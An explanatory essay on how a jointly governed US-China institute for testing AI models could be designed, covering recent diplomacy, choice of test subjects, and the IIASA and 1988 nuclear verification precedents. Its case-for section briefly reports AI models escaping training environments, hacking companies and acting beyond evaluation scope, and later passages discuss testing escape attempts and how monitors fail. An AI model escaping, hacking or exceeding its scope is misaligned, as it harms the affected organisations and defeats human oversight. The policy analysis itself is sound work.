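# How to design a neutral, jointly governed institute for AI evaluation between rival states

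## What would a joint AI evaluation institute be, and why do some people want one?

A joint AI evaluation institute would be a permanent technical body that tests advanced AI models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, for states that do not trust one another. The most important of these are the United States and China. "Joint" means that the rival states share the institute's governance, budget and staff. "Neutral" means that no single member or bloc controls it, whatever the foreign policy of the country that hosts it. No such institute exists. Governments run their own tests, and companies test their own models or sometimes hire outsiders to do it. Since 2024, the United States and China have talked on and off about sharing what they learn.

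### What an AI evaluation is

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. (Safeguards are the measures that make a model refuse or block harmful requests.)

In a simple AI evaluation, testers collect 100 short computer programs and plant one security flaw in each. They give the programs to the model one at a time, ask it to find the flaw, and compare each answer with the known location. A model that finds 62 flaws scores 62%. This test measures capability. Testers could measure safeguards instead by asking the model to write an attack on each flaw and counting how often it refuses. They could measure behaviour by leaving a way out of the test computer and watching whether the model takes it.

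Researchers call a fixed set of problems like this a benchmark. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that a benchmark usually yields a single number, and that it is hard to know how well that number carries over to the real world. The number also depends on how the testers run the test, so two teams can get different results for the same model and the same flaw without either making a mistake. Suppose a model finds a particular flaw on one try in ten. Testers who allow one attempt will measure a 10% success rate, while testers who allow ten independent attempts and count any success will measure 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

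Measuring a model is a narrower job than verification, inspection or scientific assessment, which people tend to group with it. Verification means checking that a state or company has kept a commitment, such as a promise not to release any model that scores above 50% on the flaw test. A verifier needs the score, but must also know that the tested model is the one the company released and that there is no stronger, undeclared model in a data centre. Inspection means sending people or instruments to a site to check what is there, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear plants. Scientific assessment means reading published research and summarising it for governments, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does. An institute could run excellent evaluations without inspectors or a treaty to verify, but it could not tell the US government from those evaluations alone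 that China was keeping its commitments.

### The talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, but the conversation drifted to politics and trade. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings Institution commentary by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), attributes this to mismatched delegations, since the US sent technical experts and China sent political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

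According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the talks restarted because of an announcement by Anthropic in April 2026. The company said that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown security flaws in software, and that it would not release the model to the public. President Trump visited Beijing the next month. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that neither side's official summary of the summit explicitly mentioned technology competition. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping powerful models away from non-state actors, and on May 19 China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue.

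That dialogue began in September as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington, and the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes their announcements side by side. The wording is nearly identical, except that the American announcement refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI. The White House had said that the leaders agreed on the American term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

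Bessent said on November 10 that he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Thorbecke's December 1 Bloomberg column, *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), quotes the one line on AI in China's official summary. It calls for more communication and for AI to stay "always under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). None of these statements about the meeting mentions testing. The two presidents are due to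 meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The case for an institute

One argument for shared testing is that each side discounts what the other says about AI risk, and so will discount its test results. The evidence for this mostly shows a hostile mood. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes Washington accusing China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, and Beijing accusing Washington of wanting a monopoly. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in September calling for slower development, cooperation with China and continued limits on its chip purchases, China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering". In that climate, Beijing will treat an American finding that a Chinese model is dangerous as trade policy, and Washington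 will dismiss a Chinese finding that the same model is safe as promotion.

Chinese developers are starting to use outside evaluators. Thorbecke cites an analysis of 857 model releases since 2021, in which only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer, but also lists recent exceptions. Tencent published an 81-page document on its Hy4 model that included independent third-party evaluations. DeepSeek had an outside evaluator check whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control. This is real progress, but an evaluator chosen by the developer still falls far short of one that a rival government would trust.

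The risks also cross borders. Dylan Welch's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (German Marshall Fund, 2026) lists incidents from the summer of 2026. OpenAI models broke out of their training environment and hacked both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models. Anthropic found that its models had compromised three other organisations. Google's Gemini and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, also acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same loss-of-control risks that worry American researchers.

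Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in the University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) that a laboratory that slows down alone may lose its edge, and that one that discloses a failure makes everybody else safer but bears the consequences itself. Governments face the same problem. Still, Zhang and Du argue, both countries want to contain AI-enabled cyber incidents before they spread through third countries and shared software, and the United States can act on that interest without trusting China, sharing its best models or slowing down. This is a good argument for some form of cooperation, but it does not by itself justify an institute, since an incident hotline would serve much of the same interest at a fraction of the cost.

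The argument that does support an institute is that limits on AI require an agreed way to measure it. Several people want the talks to end in actual limits. MacCarthy and Schonander quote Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that put some constraints on both countries' AI, and the analyst Paul Triolo, who thinks the two governments could define red lines around matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and biosecurity. If the governments drew a line at a 50% chance of finding a flaw, the model described earlier, which finds one on one try in ten, would be far below the line with one attempt and above it with ten. Each government could therefore sincerely report a different answer. An institute would settle on one procedure and run it once, with staff from both sides in the room. It would have to do this before the negotiators needed it, because they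 can't set a threshold until there is a way to measure it.

### The case against

The most obvious objection is leakage. Good testing needs close access to a model, and people with that access learn where the safeguards fail, how to draw out abilities that ordinary users never see, and perhaps something about how the developer built it. American policy is currently moving toward less foreign access. Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. On June 12 the US government used export controls, the laws that restrict the transfer of listed technology to foreigners, to limit foreign access to Anthropic's strongest models. MacCarthy and Schonander say that Chinese access should not even be on the agenda, and call it "politically radioactive", a phrase they take from Triolo. An institute with Chinese staff would need the US government to permit the kind of access it has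 just restricted.

The exchange would also be lopsided. Almost all of China's models are open source, so American testers can download and study them without permission, while Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access in China. If the institute provided only access to models, the United States would give up much more than it got. This imbalance may shrink, since Alibaba has kept the more powerful version of its latest flagship model closed. Washington also wants information beyond the models themselves. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) cites former US officials who say that safety talks give the United States insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities, an argument Beijing presumably knows about.

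Another worry is that the institute would be political theatre that lets both governments look responsible while the race continues. The record gives this some support. Nobody signed anything after the May summit, as Stan (2026) noted in September in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Thorbecke calls the Shenzhen understanding on military AI "the lowest imaginable bar" for cooperation. But a commentary from Fudan University (2026) credited the May summit with moving AI into a more pragmatic dialogue, and Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins told the Associated Press that a formal agreement "may be near impossible" but that the leaders only needed to create political space by acknowledging the risks. Both views could be right about the talks, but theatre is a more serious charge against an institute than against a two-day summit, because an institute that achieves nothing still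 has a budget and its reports may reassure people who ought to be worried.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose a more specific alternative, in which technical experts from the two governments would meet regularly to share what they know about a short list of risks: cyberattacks; biological, chemical and nuclear weapons; and reliability failures that could damage critical infrastructure. The experts would compare testing protocols and ways of reducing the risks, but they wouldn't bargain. Following Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, MacCarthy and Schonander call for "parallel" action, in which neither side makes its own precautions conditional on the other's. Their model is the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. Each government already thought that humans should make the decision to use them, so the two only had to negotiate when and how to say so.

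If each government will test its models because it fears them, an institute is mostly unnecessary. Neither government needs to believe the other's results, and both can pick up better methods at a meeting. An institute would also require bargaining, however technical its work, because the governments would have to negotiate its charter, budget and site. So the disagreement is about whether the two countries mainly lack good methods or results that both believe. For now they probably lack methods more, and the modest exchange looks like the better first step. That would change once either side's restraint depended on the other's, which is the situation McGuire and Triolo are planning for. MacCarthy and Schonander themselves allow that the talks might eventually cover red lines, after a period of confidence-building, and could grow into a more structured global institution, provided that it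 never regulates.

### Who has proposed shared bodies

The idea of pooling AI evaluations predates the current talks. In 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed an international consortium of AI developers and outside risk evaluators. They listed six publicly known outside testers, including the Alignment Research Center, Apollo Research and the RAND Corporation, but did not present the list as complete. They worried that the evaluators were too few and too alike, that effort was going to the wrong places, and that commercial incentives would lower standards. The consortium would have set priorities, delegated evaluations and accredited the evaluators. The plan was meant to coordinate companies and testers, not to resolve distrust between governments.

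In May 2026, OpenAI backed a global AI body of governments, led by the United States and including China, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. The body would develop safety benchmarks for advanced models, share information on risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk uses. The benchmark work is close to what a joint institute would do. But a body led by one rival is not neutral, and it is hard to see why Beijing would accept its findings more readily than those of an American agency.

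Existing organisations have a similar problem. China does not belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of national testing bodies. It has its own project, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body that opened in Shanghai in July 2026.

### The closest precedent

Rival superpowers have shared a research institute before. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Its first director, Howard Raiffa, described its origin in a 1992 talk, reproduced in IIASA's *A systems analysis legacy spanning 50 years*. In 1966 President Lyndon Johnson called for American and Soviet scientists to work together on problems common to all advanced societies, such as energy, the oceans and health. He enlisted McGeorge Bundy, a former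 White House adviser, who found a willing partner in Jermen Gvishiani, a senior Soviet science official. The two men decided that the institute would be more stable with more than two members, and Gvishiani pushed to include East Germany, which the United States did not recognise. They got round this by making the institute non-governmental. The American money came from the government's National Science Foundation but passed through the non-governmental National Academy of Sciences. In October 1972 organisations from twelve countries founded the institute by signing its charter in London. Johnson's proposal had excluded military and space matters from the start, but it would be much harder to keep military matters out of an institute that tests how well a model can break into computers.

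## What should it test, and what should it leave alone?

An AI evaluation institute couldn't exclude everything with a military use, so its founders would have to consider what sensitive information testing each possible subject would reveal.

### What cooperation could give away

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four risks of working with a rival on AI safety. The work could advance dangerous AI capabilities generally. It could help the rival in particular to catch up. It could expose secrets about something other than AI, such as the weak points in a country's digital infrastructure. And it could give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software. They then rate four areas of research on each risk:

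| Research area | Advances dangerous capabilities generally | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes secrets | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

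Protocols are written procedures, such as rules for reporting an AI incident. They are the safest option because drafting them mostly means writing down what both sides already know. The main danger is political, since states and companies have often used standards bodies to advance their own interests.

Verification mechanisms do nearly as well. These are technical checks on a claim, such as how much computing power went into training a model. The parties can agree beforehand exactly what a check will reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The remaining worry is that one side will build in a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance. To prevent this, the researchers suggest developing the tools in public and paying people to find bugs.

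Infrastructure means shared computers and software, which a rival can repurpose or tamper with. Some of it is harmless, such as Inspect, the testing software that the UK's AI Safety Institute built and the International Network has used in a pilot exercise.

Evaluations are harder to share because the techniques that draw out a model's best performance also make it more useful. Telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their products. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for. And experts who design a test about weapons have to share some of what they know.

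Still, no rating in the table is worse than "moderate", and Bucknall and colleagues say their ratings are no reason to avoid joint work on evaluations. They published in April 2025, a year before Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos because of the security flaws it could find. Cyber evaluations would probably get a worse rating today.

### Three candidate tests

The single row for evaluations covers tests that differ a great deal, so it helps to run the four risks over some particular ones.

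One candidate is resistance to misuse in several languages. Testers would translate a set of harmful requests into, say, English, Mandarin, Arabic and Swahili, and count how often the model refuses in each. Rivals have a reason to share this work, since no single team is likely to have all the linguistic and cultural knowledge it requires. Learning that a model refuses less often in Swahili doesn't help anyone build a stronger one. The requests can be about ordinary crimes such as fraud, so they needn't contain state secrets. The sensitive product is the list of requests the model answered, which anyone could use until the developer fixed the problem.

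Testing cyber capability is riskier, though how much riskier depends on the test's design. The planted-flaw test described earlier exposes nothing about either country's networks, and an attack on an invented program is useless outside the test. But finding planted flaws in small programs may be weak evidence that a model could break into a bank. Testers who want realism will ask for widely used software or a copy of a real network, and then every success gives both delegations a working attack. Either version would also teach each side the other's techniques for getting the most out of a model. The institute could accept that disclosure for tests on invented programs, but it should refuse to test on real infrastructure.

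Knowledge useful for biological weapons is the hardest to share, because the test questions are sensitive. A useful test has to ask about the obstacles between a would-be attacker and a working weapon, so the people writing it must know what those are, and the answer key puts that knowledge in one document. Even without the answers, the questions reveal which steps a country's defence scientists consider difficult. Inventing the material works less well than it does for software, because testers would learn little about real pathogens from a made-up one. Questions about harmless organisms would be safer, but they measure general laboratory knowledge, which is only part of what the test is for. Bucknall and colleagues mention early prototypes of test environments that keep the questions private, but a joint staff would still have to write the questions and mark the answers.

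### How IIASA chose its subjects

McDonald (1998), in *Scientific Cooperation as a Bridge Across the Cold War Divide*, calls IIASA's early agreement to avoid strategic subjects "undoubtedly essential". The members still disagreed about what kind of research to do. The Soviet side wanted the institute to concentrate on methods, while the Western members thought it would be worthless without applied research.

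Howard Raiffa, the first director, toured the members' capitals and collected a list of suggested projects in each. No project had support everywhere, so he put together a portfolio with something for each member. To guard against interference, he also planned a group working purely on methods, which the institute could fall back on if governments meddled with its other work. He had the applied projects deal with long-range problems, which seemed less likely to provoke governments.

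Global modelling, meaning computer models of the world's future, needed its own compromise. Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrialist involved in founding IIASA, hoped the institute would work on it, but Solly Zuckerman, the British government's chief scientific adviser, was opposed. IIASA built no global models itself but held conferences where modellers from around the world had to document their work and sceptics could question it, which pleased both sides.

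The Council, IIASA's governing body, was more cautious than the institute's director, Raiffa. In 1974 he proposed a summer exercise on the Law of the Sea negotiations, in which scientists and others would explore models of subjects like the economics of mining manganese nodules from the deep seabed. The Council rejected it as too involved with politics. Twenty years later, with the Cold War over, the Council's strong support for research on live negotiations, including those on global warming, was almost taken for granted, according to McDonald.

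An AI institute could copy the methods group directly, with researchers studying how many attempts to allow a model, how to report uncertainty, and how to tell whether a model saw the test questions during training. The conferences are also worth copying, because American and Chinese evaluators could use them to document and defend tests they have already run before anyone runs a joint one. But focusing on long-range research would give an AI institute little protection from political disputes, because governments want to know about the models that companies are releasing now. The Council found even seabed mining too political, so it would hardly have approved a test of whether a member's best-known product could hack a bank.

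### The Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union once measured something much more sensitive together. In 1974 they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the energy released by the Hiroshima bomb. The US Senate didn't consent to the treaty until 1990, though both governments said they were observing it. During the 1980s the United States repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

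The accusations rested on measurements made from a great distance. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain that American analysts estimated Soviet yields from seismic waves, with a formula of the form

M = A + B log q + bias correction

where M is the seismic magnitude, q is the yield in kilotons, and A and B are constants worked out from earlier explosions. Those explosions took place in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the Soviet test sites weakens them less, so the same explosion looks bigger there. The bias correction is meant to allow for this, and leaving it out can cause a huge error. In 1965 an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska came out at 300 kilotons on the Nevada formula. Even so, US analysts adopted only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, and legal Soviet tests near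 the limit could therefore look like violations.

The Reagan administration wanted to measure explosions on site instead, with a method called CORRTEX. Technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and instruments record how quickly the cable shortens. A larger explosion produces a faster initial shock wave, so the speed gives an estimate of the yield. Lamb, a physicist at the University of Illinois, called the approach more intrusive than seismic methods. The Soviets preferred seismic measurements calibrated with on-site readings.

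In December 1987 the American and Soviet foreign ministers, George Shultz and Eduard Shevardnadze, announced that their countries would try out both sides' methods on two explosions, one at each side's test site. The yields would be at least 100 kilotons and approach 150. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Nuclear Test-Experimental Science*, the 1988 annual report of its testing programme, describes the preparations. Specialists met in Geneva, held long seminars on how their instruments worked, and exchanged data on past tests. The Americans gave the Soviets a CORRTEX unit to take apart. The talks didn't produce an agreed technique, but each side came to understand the other's.

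The first explosion, Kearsarge, was in Nevada on August 17, 1988, at a depth of 2,020 feet. The second, Shagan, was on September 14 at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan, at 2,107 feet. At both sites the two countries placed sensors in the hole containing the bomb and in a second hole nearby. The Americans ran six CORRTEX cables down each hole. The Soviets used a similar cable system called MIZ and sets of electrical pins that register when the shock wave arrives. Both sides could also take seismic readings from distant stations. They had agreed to use the yield measured in the bomb's own hole as the standard for each explosion.

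Much of the work was mundane. The two sides argued at length about the width of the holes and the density of the material packed around the bomb. The Nevada hole was 96 inches across, dry, and packed with garnet sand around the bomb, while the Soviet hole was 36 inches across, wet, and packed with iron ore. The Americans had to supply 50-hertz electricity for the Soviet equipment and run a 15-minute countdown with no pauses. Most of the interpreters for technical conversations had little technical training. A Department of Energy manager told the Los Angeles Times that the Nevada test cost $25 million and had no purpose except to demonstrate the monitoring methods (*Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat*).

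The results were slightly embarrassing for Washington. According to press reports cited by van der Vink and Paine, CORRTEX put the Nevada explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, over the treaty limit. The Soviet news agency TASS pointed out that the seismic method the Americans distrusted had given 140. The State Department said the explosion complied with the treaty, and it may well have, since CORRTEX's claimed accuracy was only about 30%. For the Soviet explosion, Sykes and Ekstrom's *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations* (1989) combined two kinds of seismic measurement and estimated 113 kilotons. *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion of the joint verification experiment* (Priestley, Walter and colleagues, 1990) estimated 118 from four stations within 750 kilometres of the site.

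On the day of the Nevada test, the White House said it hoped to give the Soviets the information they needed to accept routine use of CORRTEX, and that agreement on verification would allow ratification of the treaty and a companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions (Reagan Library, 1988). The negotiators finished detailed verification protocols that included on-site measurement, and in September 1990 the Senate unanimously consented to both treaties. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the confidence built during the experiment with making ratification possible. It also quotes Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada and thought the main result was the chance to talk to American nuclear physicists.

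### Why capability is harder to measure than yield

Yield is a single physical quantity. Each explosion released some definite number of kilotons, and every instrument at the site was there to estimate that number. This meant that the methods could check one another, and that combining them reduced the error. Van der Vink and Paine give the rule. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is

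F = K^(1/√Z)

If a method has an uncertainty factor of 2, about 95% of its readings for a 150-kiloton explosion will fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining three such methods reduces the factor to about 1.5 and narrows the range to between 100 and 225 kilotons.

"Dangerous capability" has no agreed unit, so this arithmetic doesn't apply. Suppose an American team finds that a model spots 62% of planted flaws, and a Chinese team finds that the same model breaks into 35% of simulated networks. The average, 48.5%, isn't a better estimate of anything, because the teams measured different skills, even if both measured them perfectly. Their scores also depend on how they ran the tests.

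The two governments could define a unit by agreement, such as the percentage of 100 invented programs in which a model finds the flaw within ten attempts, using specified tools. That would be arbitrary, but so to some extent was the 150-kiloton limit. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons and Nixon proposed 100, before the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. The bigger problem is that developers can train their models towards a known test until a high score means very little, whereas a kiloton meant the same thing in 1988 as it had in 1974. The institute would therefore have to keep writing new programs and showing that they were as hard as the old ones.

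The procedure carries over to AI better than the measurement does. The institute could take one Chinese model and one older American model and have each national team test both models, using its own methods, while the other team watches. Before that, the teams would exchange test software, as the Americans did with the CORRTEX unit. The result would be a list of reasons why the scores differ, which is less satisfying than a number but would be very useful to anyone who later had to negotiate a limit.

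### The danger of being too harmless

The subjects that both governments accept easily may include nothing that either of them needs. Bucknall and colleagues rate only the risks and don't try to compare the benefits, so their ratings can't show whether a subject meets a need. If a founder chose only by the lowest risk rating, the institute would write protocols.

The nuclear case is a reason to worry about starting small. The 150-kiloton limit didn't take effect until 1976, which gave both countries almost two years to test larger warheads. The director of Livermore later testified that the United States had got the data it needed for its next generation of strategic weapons, and that he assumed the Soviets had too. Between 1976 and ratification, the two countries carried out about 500 more underground explosions.

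Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations favoured CORRTEX partly because it couldn't be used to police a complete ban on nuclear testing. It needs a cable in the ground beforehand, so it can't detect a secret explosion. Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had set up its own seismic stations near the Soviet test site, and both authors plainly wanted to reach a ban faster. But an opponent of a ban supports their account. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left the Pentagon, wrote in 1988 that some officials saw the limitations of CORRTEX as "virtues", because time spent on it made demands for a complete ban easier to resist. An AI institute that spent five years comparing refusal rates in different languages could be just as convenient for governments that didn't want limits.

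The institute should look for subjects that matter a lot and can be tested without revealing much sensitive information. The best candidate is probably loss of control. The institute would test whether a model tries to get out of its test computer and whether a monitoring system catches it. Officials in both countries already worry about this, and the test needs no pathogens or power grids. Bucknall and colleagues say that evaluating control and monitoring systems doesn't seem to carry the same risks as evaluating models directly. Anyone who learns how a monitor fails can still use that knowledge, but it is much easier to share than weapons expertise.

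The institute could start with methods, using models that anyone can download, and run the paired experiment on the two national models as soon as its staff agree on the rules. Tests of loss of control and of misuse in several languages could come next. Cyber tests on invented programs should wait until both governments have seen that the institute can keep a secret. The charter should still set a date by which the governing body must vote on these tests, because otherwise the institute will probably keep testing only the easy subjects. It should never run tests on real networks or unpatched software.

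Testing AI models for biological weapons risks should stay with national governments for the foreseeable future. The institute could still write a common procedure covering who marks the answers, how many attempts a model gets and what counts as a pass. Each country would then apply it with its own secret questions. Neither would have to believe the other's scores, but both would know what kind of test produced them.

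## Who would govern and pay for it?

A governing body that votes on sensitive tests needs voting rules that neither side can exploit. IIASA's founders spent years on this problem and on the questions of who would run the institute and who would pay for it.

### IIASA's bargain

In Moscow in the summer of 1969, Bundy, Gvishiani and a few others worked out much of the deal during a walk in the woods. According to Raiffa, they agreed that the institute's director would be American, the chairman of its Council would be Soviet, and its working language would be English.

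The division of the top posts suited both sides because the Soviets wanted a powerful Council and the Americans wanted a director who could act freely. But the agreement was only oral, and a new American team soon took over the negotiations because it would have been awkward for Bundy, a Democrat, to represent Richard Nixon's Republican administration. Charles Maechling, a lawyer on the new team, later said that its leader, Philip Handler, never heard about the agreement and wouldn't have felt bound by it. According to McDonald, the deal survived because Handler's team expected the same division anyway. The founders of an AI institute should put the division of top posts in writing.

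An AI institute may also need to divide the top posts differently. Its director would decide how to run the tests, so both governments would probably want that job, and neither would think the Council chair was a fair swap. A director from a third country, acceptable to both, seems more realistic.

Gvishiani proposed English as the working language. At the first Council meeting, he interrupted the Soviet member, who had begun in Russian, and asked him to try English. He also interrupted the French member, who was speaking in French, and joked that if the Russians could manage English, surely a Frenchman could. An AI institute could also do its paperwork in English, although its staff would have to test models in Chinese.

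The 1970 plan set a budget of $3 million. The United States and the Soviet Union would each pay a third, and the other members would split the last third evenly. The negotiators considered basing dues on national income or science budgets, but even East Germany and Poland, which stood to gain from that, preferred the simpler formula. East Germany insisted on paying as much as West Germany, and Bulgaria paid the same as Japan.

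Raiffa remembered larger sums, with each superpower paying $2 million a year. He also said that later members each paid the same amount as the original six smaller ones, instead of splitting a fixed third of the budget with them. If the smaller members split a fixed $2 million, an increase from six to ten cuts each one's dues from $333,000 to $200,000 and raises no new money. If each newcomer pays $333,000, the total budget rises from $6 million to $7.3 million, and each superpower's share falls from 33% to 27%. An AI institute should choose the second arrangement, because it would then depend less on the two members most likely to quarrel.

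The Americans said they would increase their contribution if the experiment worked. Raiffa called it a "terrible error" to think the increase would be easy to get, because the people who had created the institute lost power and their successors were hard to persuade. In 1982 the Soviet dues were $1.92 million, and American prices had more than doubled over the previous decade. IIASA's original $6 million would be worth nearly $50 million today, and an AI institute would also need a lot of computing time. The AI institute's charter should raise dues automatically as testing costs rise.

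IIASA can penalise members that don't pay. In 2017 its Council reduced India to observer status until it paid what it owed, according to IIASA's annual report. A council would probably be much less willing to do this to a member that provides a third of the budget.

### How the vetoes worked

In 1970 both sides agreed that decisions would need a four-fifths majority, which would give East and West an effective veto each. By October 1971 they had settled on a simple majority of the Council, provided that three fourths of the founding members were in favour. (Raiffa recalled that the veto applied only to key issues.)

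The new three-fourths rule was slightly easier to satisfy than the old four-fifths rule. The institute then had eight prospective founders, five Western and three Eastern. A four-fifths majority required seven votes, so the West would have needed two Eastern votes. A three-fourths majority required six, so the West would have needed only one, and all three Eastern members would have had to vote together to block a proposal the West supported.

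Five of IIASA's twelve founding members were Eastern (the Soviet Union, East Germany, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria) and seven were Western, counting Japan. A three-fourths majority took nine votes, so the Western members needed at least two Eastern votes, and the Eastern members needed at least four Western ones.

Counting only the founders protected this balance as the institute grew. If the rule had counted all members, and IIASA had grown to twenty with still only five from the East, the other fifteen would have had the three fourths needed to pass any measure. Because only the founders counted, a measure would still have needed at least two Eastern votes, even after eight countries joined. Of the five countries that did join between 1973 and 1977, only Hungary belonged to the Eastern bloc.

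IIASA's voting rule wouldn't protect China. Blocking a measure there took four founders, so neither superpower could do it alone. The Soviet Union could count on its four Eastern allies for the other three votes. China has no comparable bloc, so in an institute with twelve founders it would have to find three partners willing to side with it against the United States every time it wanted to block a measure.

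A simpler rule would require a majority that includes both the United States and China. In an institute with eight members, a measure would need five votes, so the two countries would have to persuade three others. The other six could not pass a measure that either country opposed.

IIASA's Council hardly ever voted, but its voting rules probably still made members work hard for consensus, because each side knew that the other could block a decision. Raiffa could recall only one real vote, on where to put the institute, and described a charter as "a contingency plan if things fall apart". McDonald agrees that nearly all the Council's decisions were by consensus.

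The veto in an AI institute should cover the charter, the budget, the choice of director, new members and new categories of test. Once the Council has approved a category, no member should be able to stop a particular test within it. Otherwise a government would be most tempted to veto a test when it expected one of its own companies' models to do badly.

### The cost of mutual control

IIASA also had a veto over even small payments. At first, the Council put about $200,000 in Raiffa's personal bank account in Boston, but Letov, the Soviet deputy director, had to countersign every cheque. Raiffa was in the United States and Letov was often in Moscow, so a $50 cheque could take three weeks to come back, or might not come back at all.

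Bundy, then president of the Ford Foundation, helped solve the problem. The foundation gave Raiffa a discretionary fund of $300,000, about 5% of a $6 million budget. He spent the money without asking first, then asked the Council to refill the fund if it agreed with what he had done, which it always did.

Delays like this would be worse for AI testing. An executive order of June 2026 encourages American developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before release. If an AI institute got a similar window, a three-week wait for permission to buy computing time would use up most of it. The director should therefore have a fund from the first day, and an American and a Chinese auditor should check the spending afterwards. Beijing would probably not accept an American foundation as the donor, so the two governments should contribute equally.

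### Why IIASA was non-governmental

America's refusal to recognise East Germany nearly ended the project several times. In 1966 Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected to Johnson's proposal because it might undercut that policy, and Johnson delayed it for months. In 1968 the planners invited West Germans but not East Germans to a meeting at the University of Sussex, although Zuckerman hinted that Gvishiani could bring an East German on his team. At the last moment the Soviets, Poles and East Germans cancelled because of tensions over Berlin. Gvishiani later said that East German participation had taken on "an unnecessary level of importance" in the dispute.

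Making the institute non-governmental avoided this problem. It also kept the Soviet Foreign Ministry largely uninvolved, which gave Gvishiani more room to negotiate and made it easier for good Soviet scientists to take part.

The label was partly false. When four of the negotiators met in London in December 1970, they called the meeting "completely informal and unofficial", but each confirmed for the record that he had authority to negotiate for his government. The US State Department also intervened, threatening to hold up the money when the Soviets wanted to remove the phrase "advanced societies" from the charter. Raiffa said it took six months to agree on "modern societies" instead.

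IIASA still brings together countries that are hostile to each other. Its published list of Council members, from the term of a chair appointed for 2024 to 2026, includes people from the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran. China's member comes from its National Natural Science Foundation, a government funding agency, so "non-governmental" can be a fairly loose description.

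An AI institute would have less need for this arrangement in one respect, because the United States and China recognise each other. Taiwan is the nearest equivalent to East Germany, and the founders could avoid a dispute over recognising it by leaving it out.

The bigger difference is that IIASA avoided strategic subjects, so governments could stay in the background. They can't do that with AI testing. The June executive order also sets up a classified test of cyber capabilities, which security agencies will use to decide which models need special scrutiny. An American academy that joined an AI institute couldn't tell its Chinese colleagues the threshold for that scrutiny or give them information covered by export controls, even if the academy were non-governmental.

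Companies own the models, so a charter signed by a president or an academy wouldn't by itself give the institute any to test. The institute would need separate contracts with the developers.

Those companies shouldn't have votes or provide the money. Starting in 1979, American corporations paid for some IIASA projects of interest to industry, and McDonald recommends that future institutes consider relying more on industry and philanthropists. This is sensible for an institute that studies forests, but an institute that tests its donors' products would have a serious conflict of interest.

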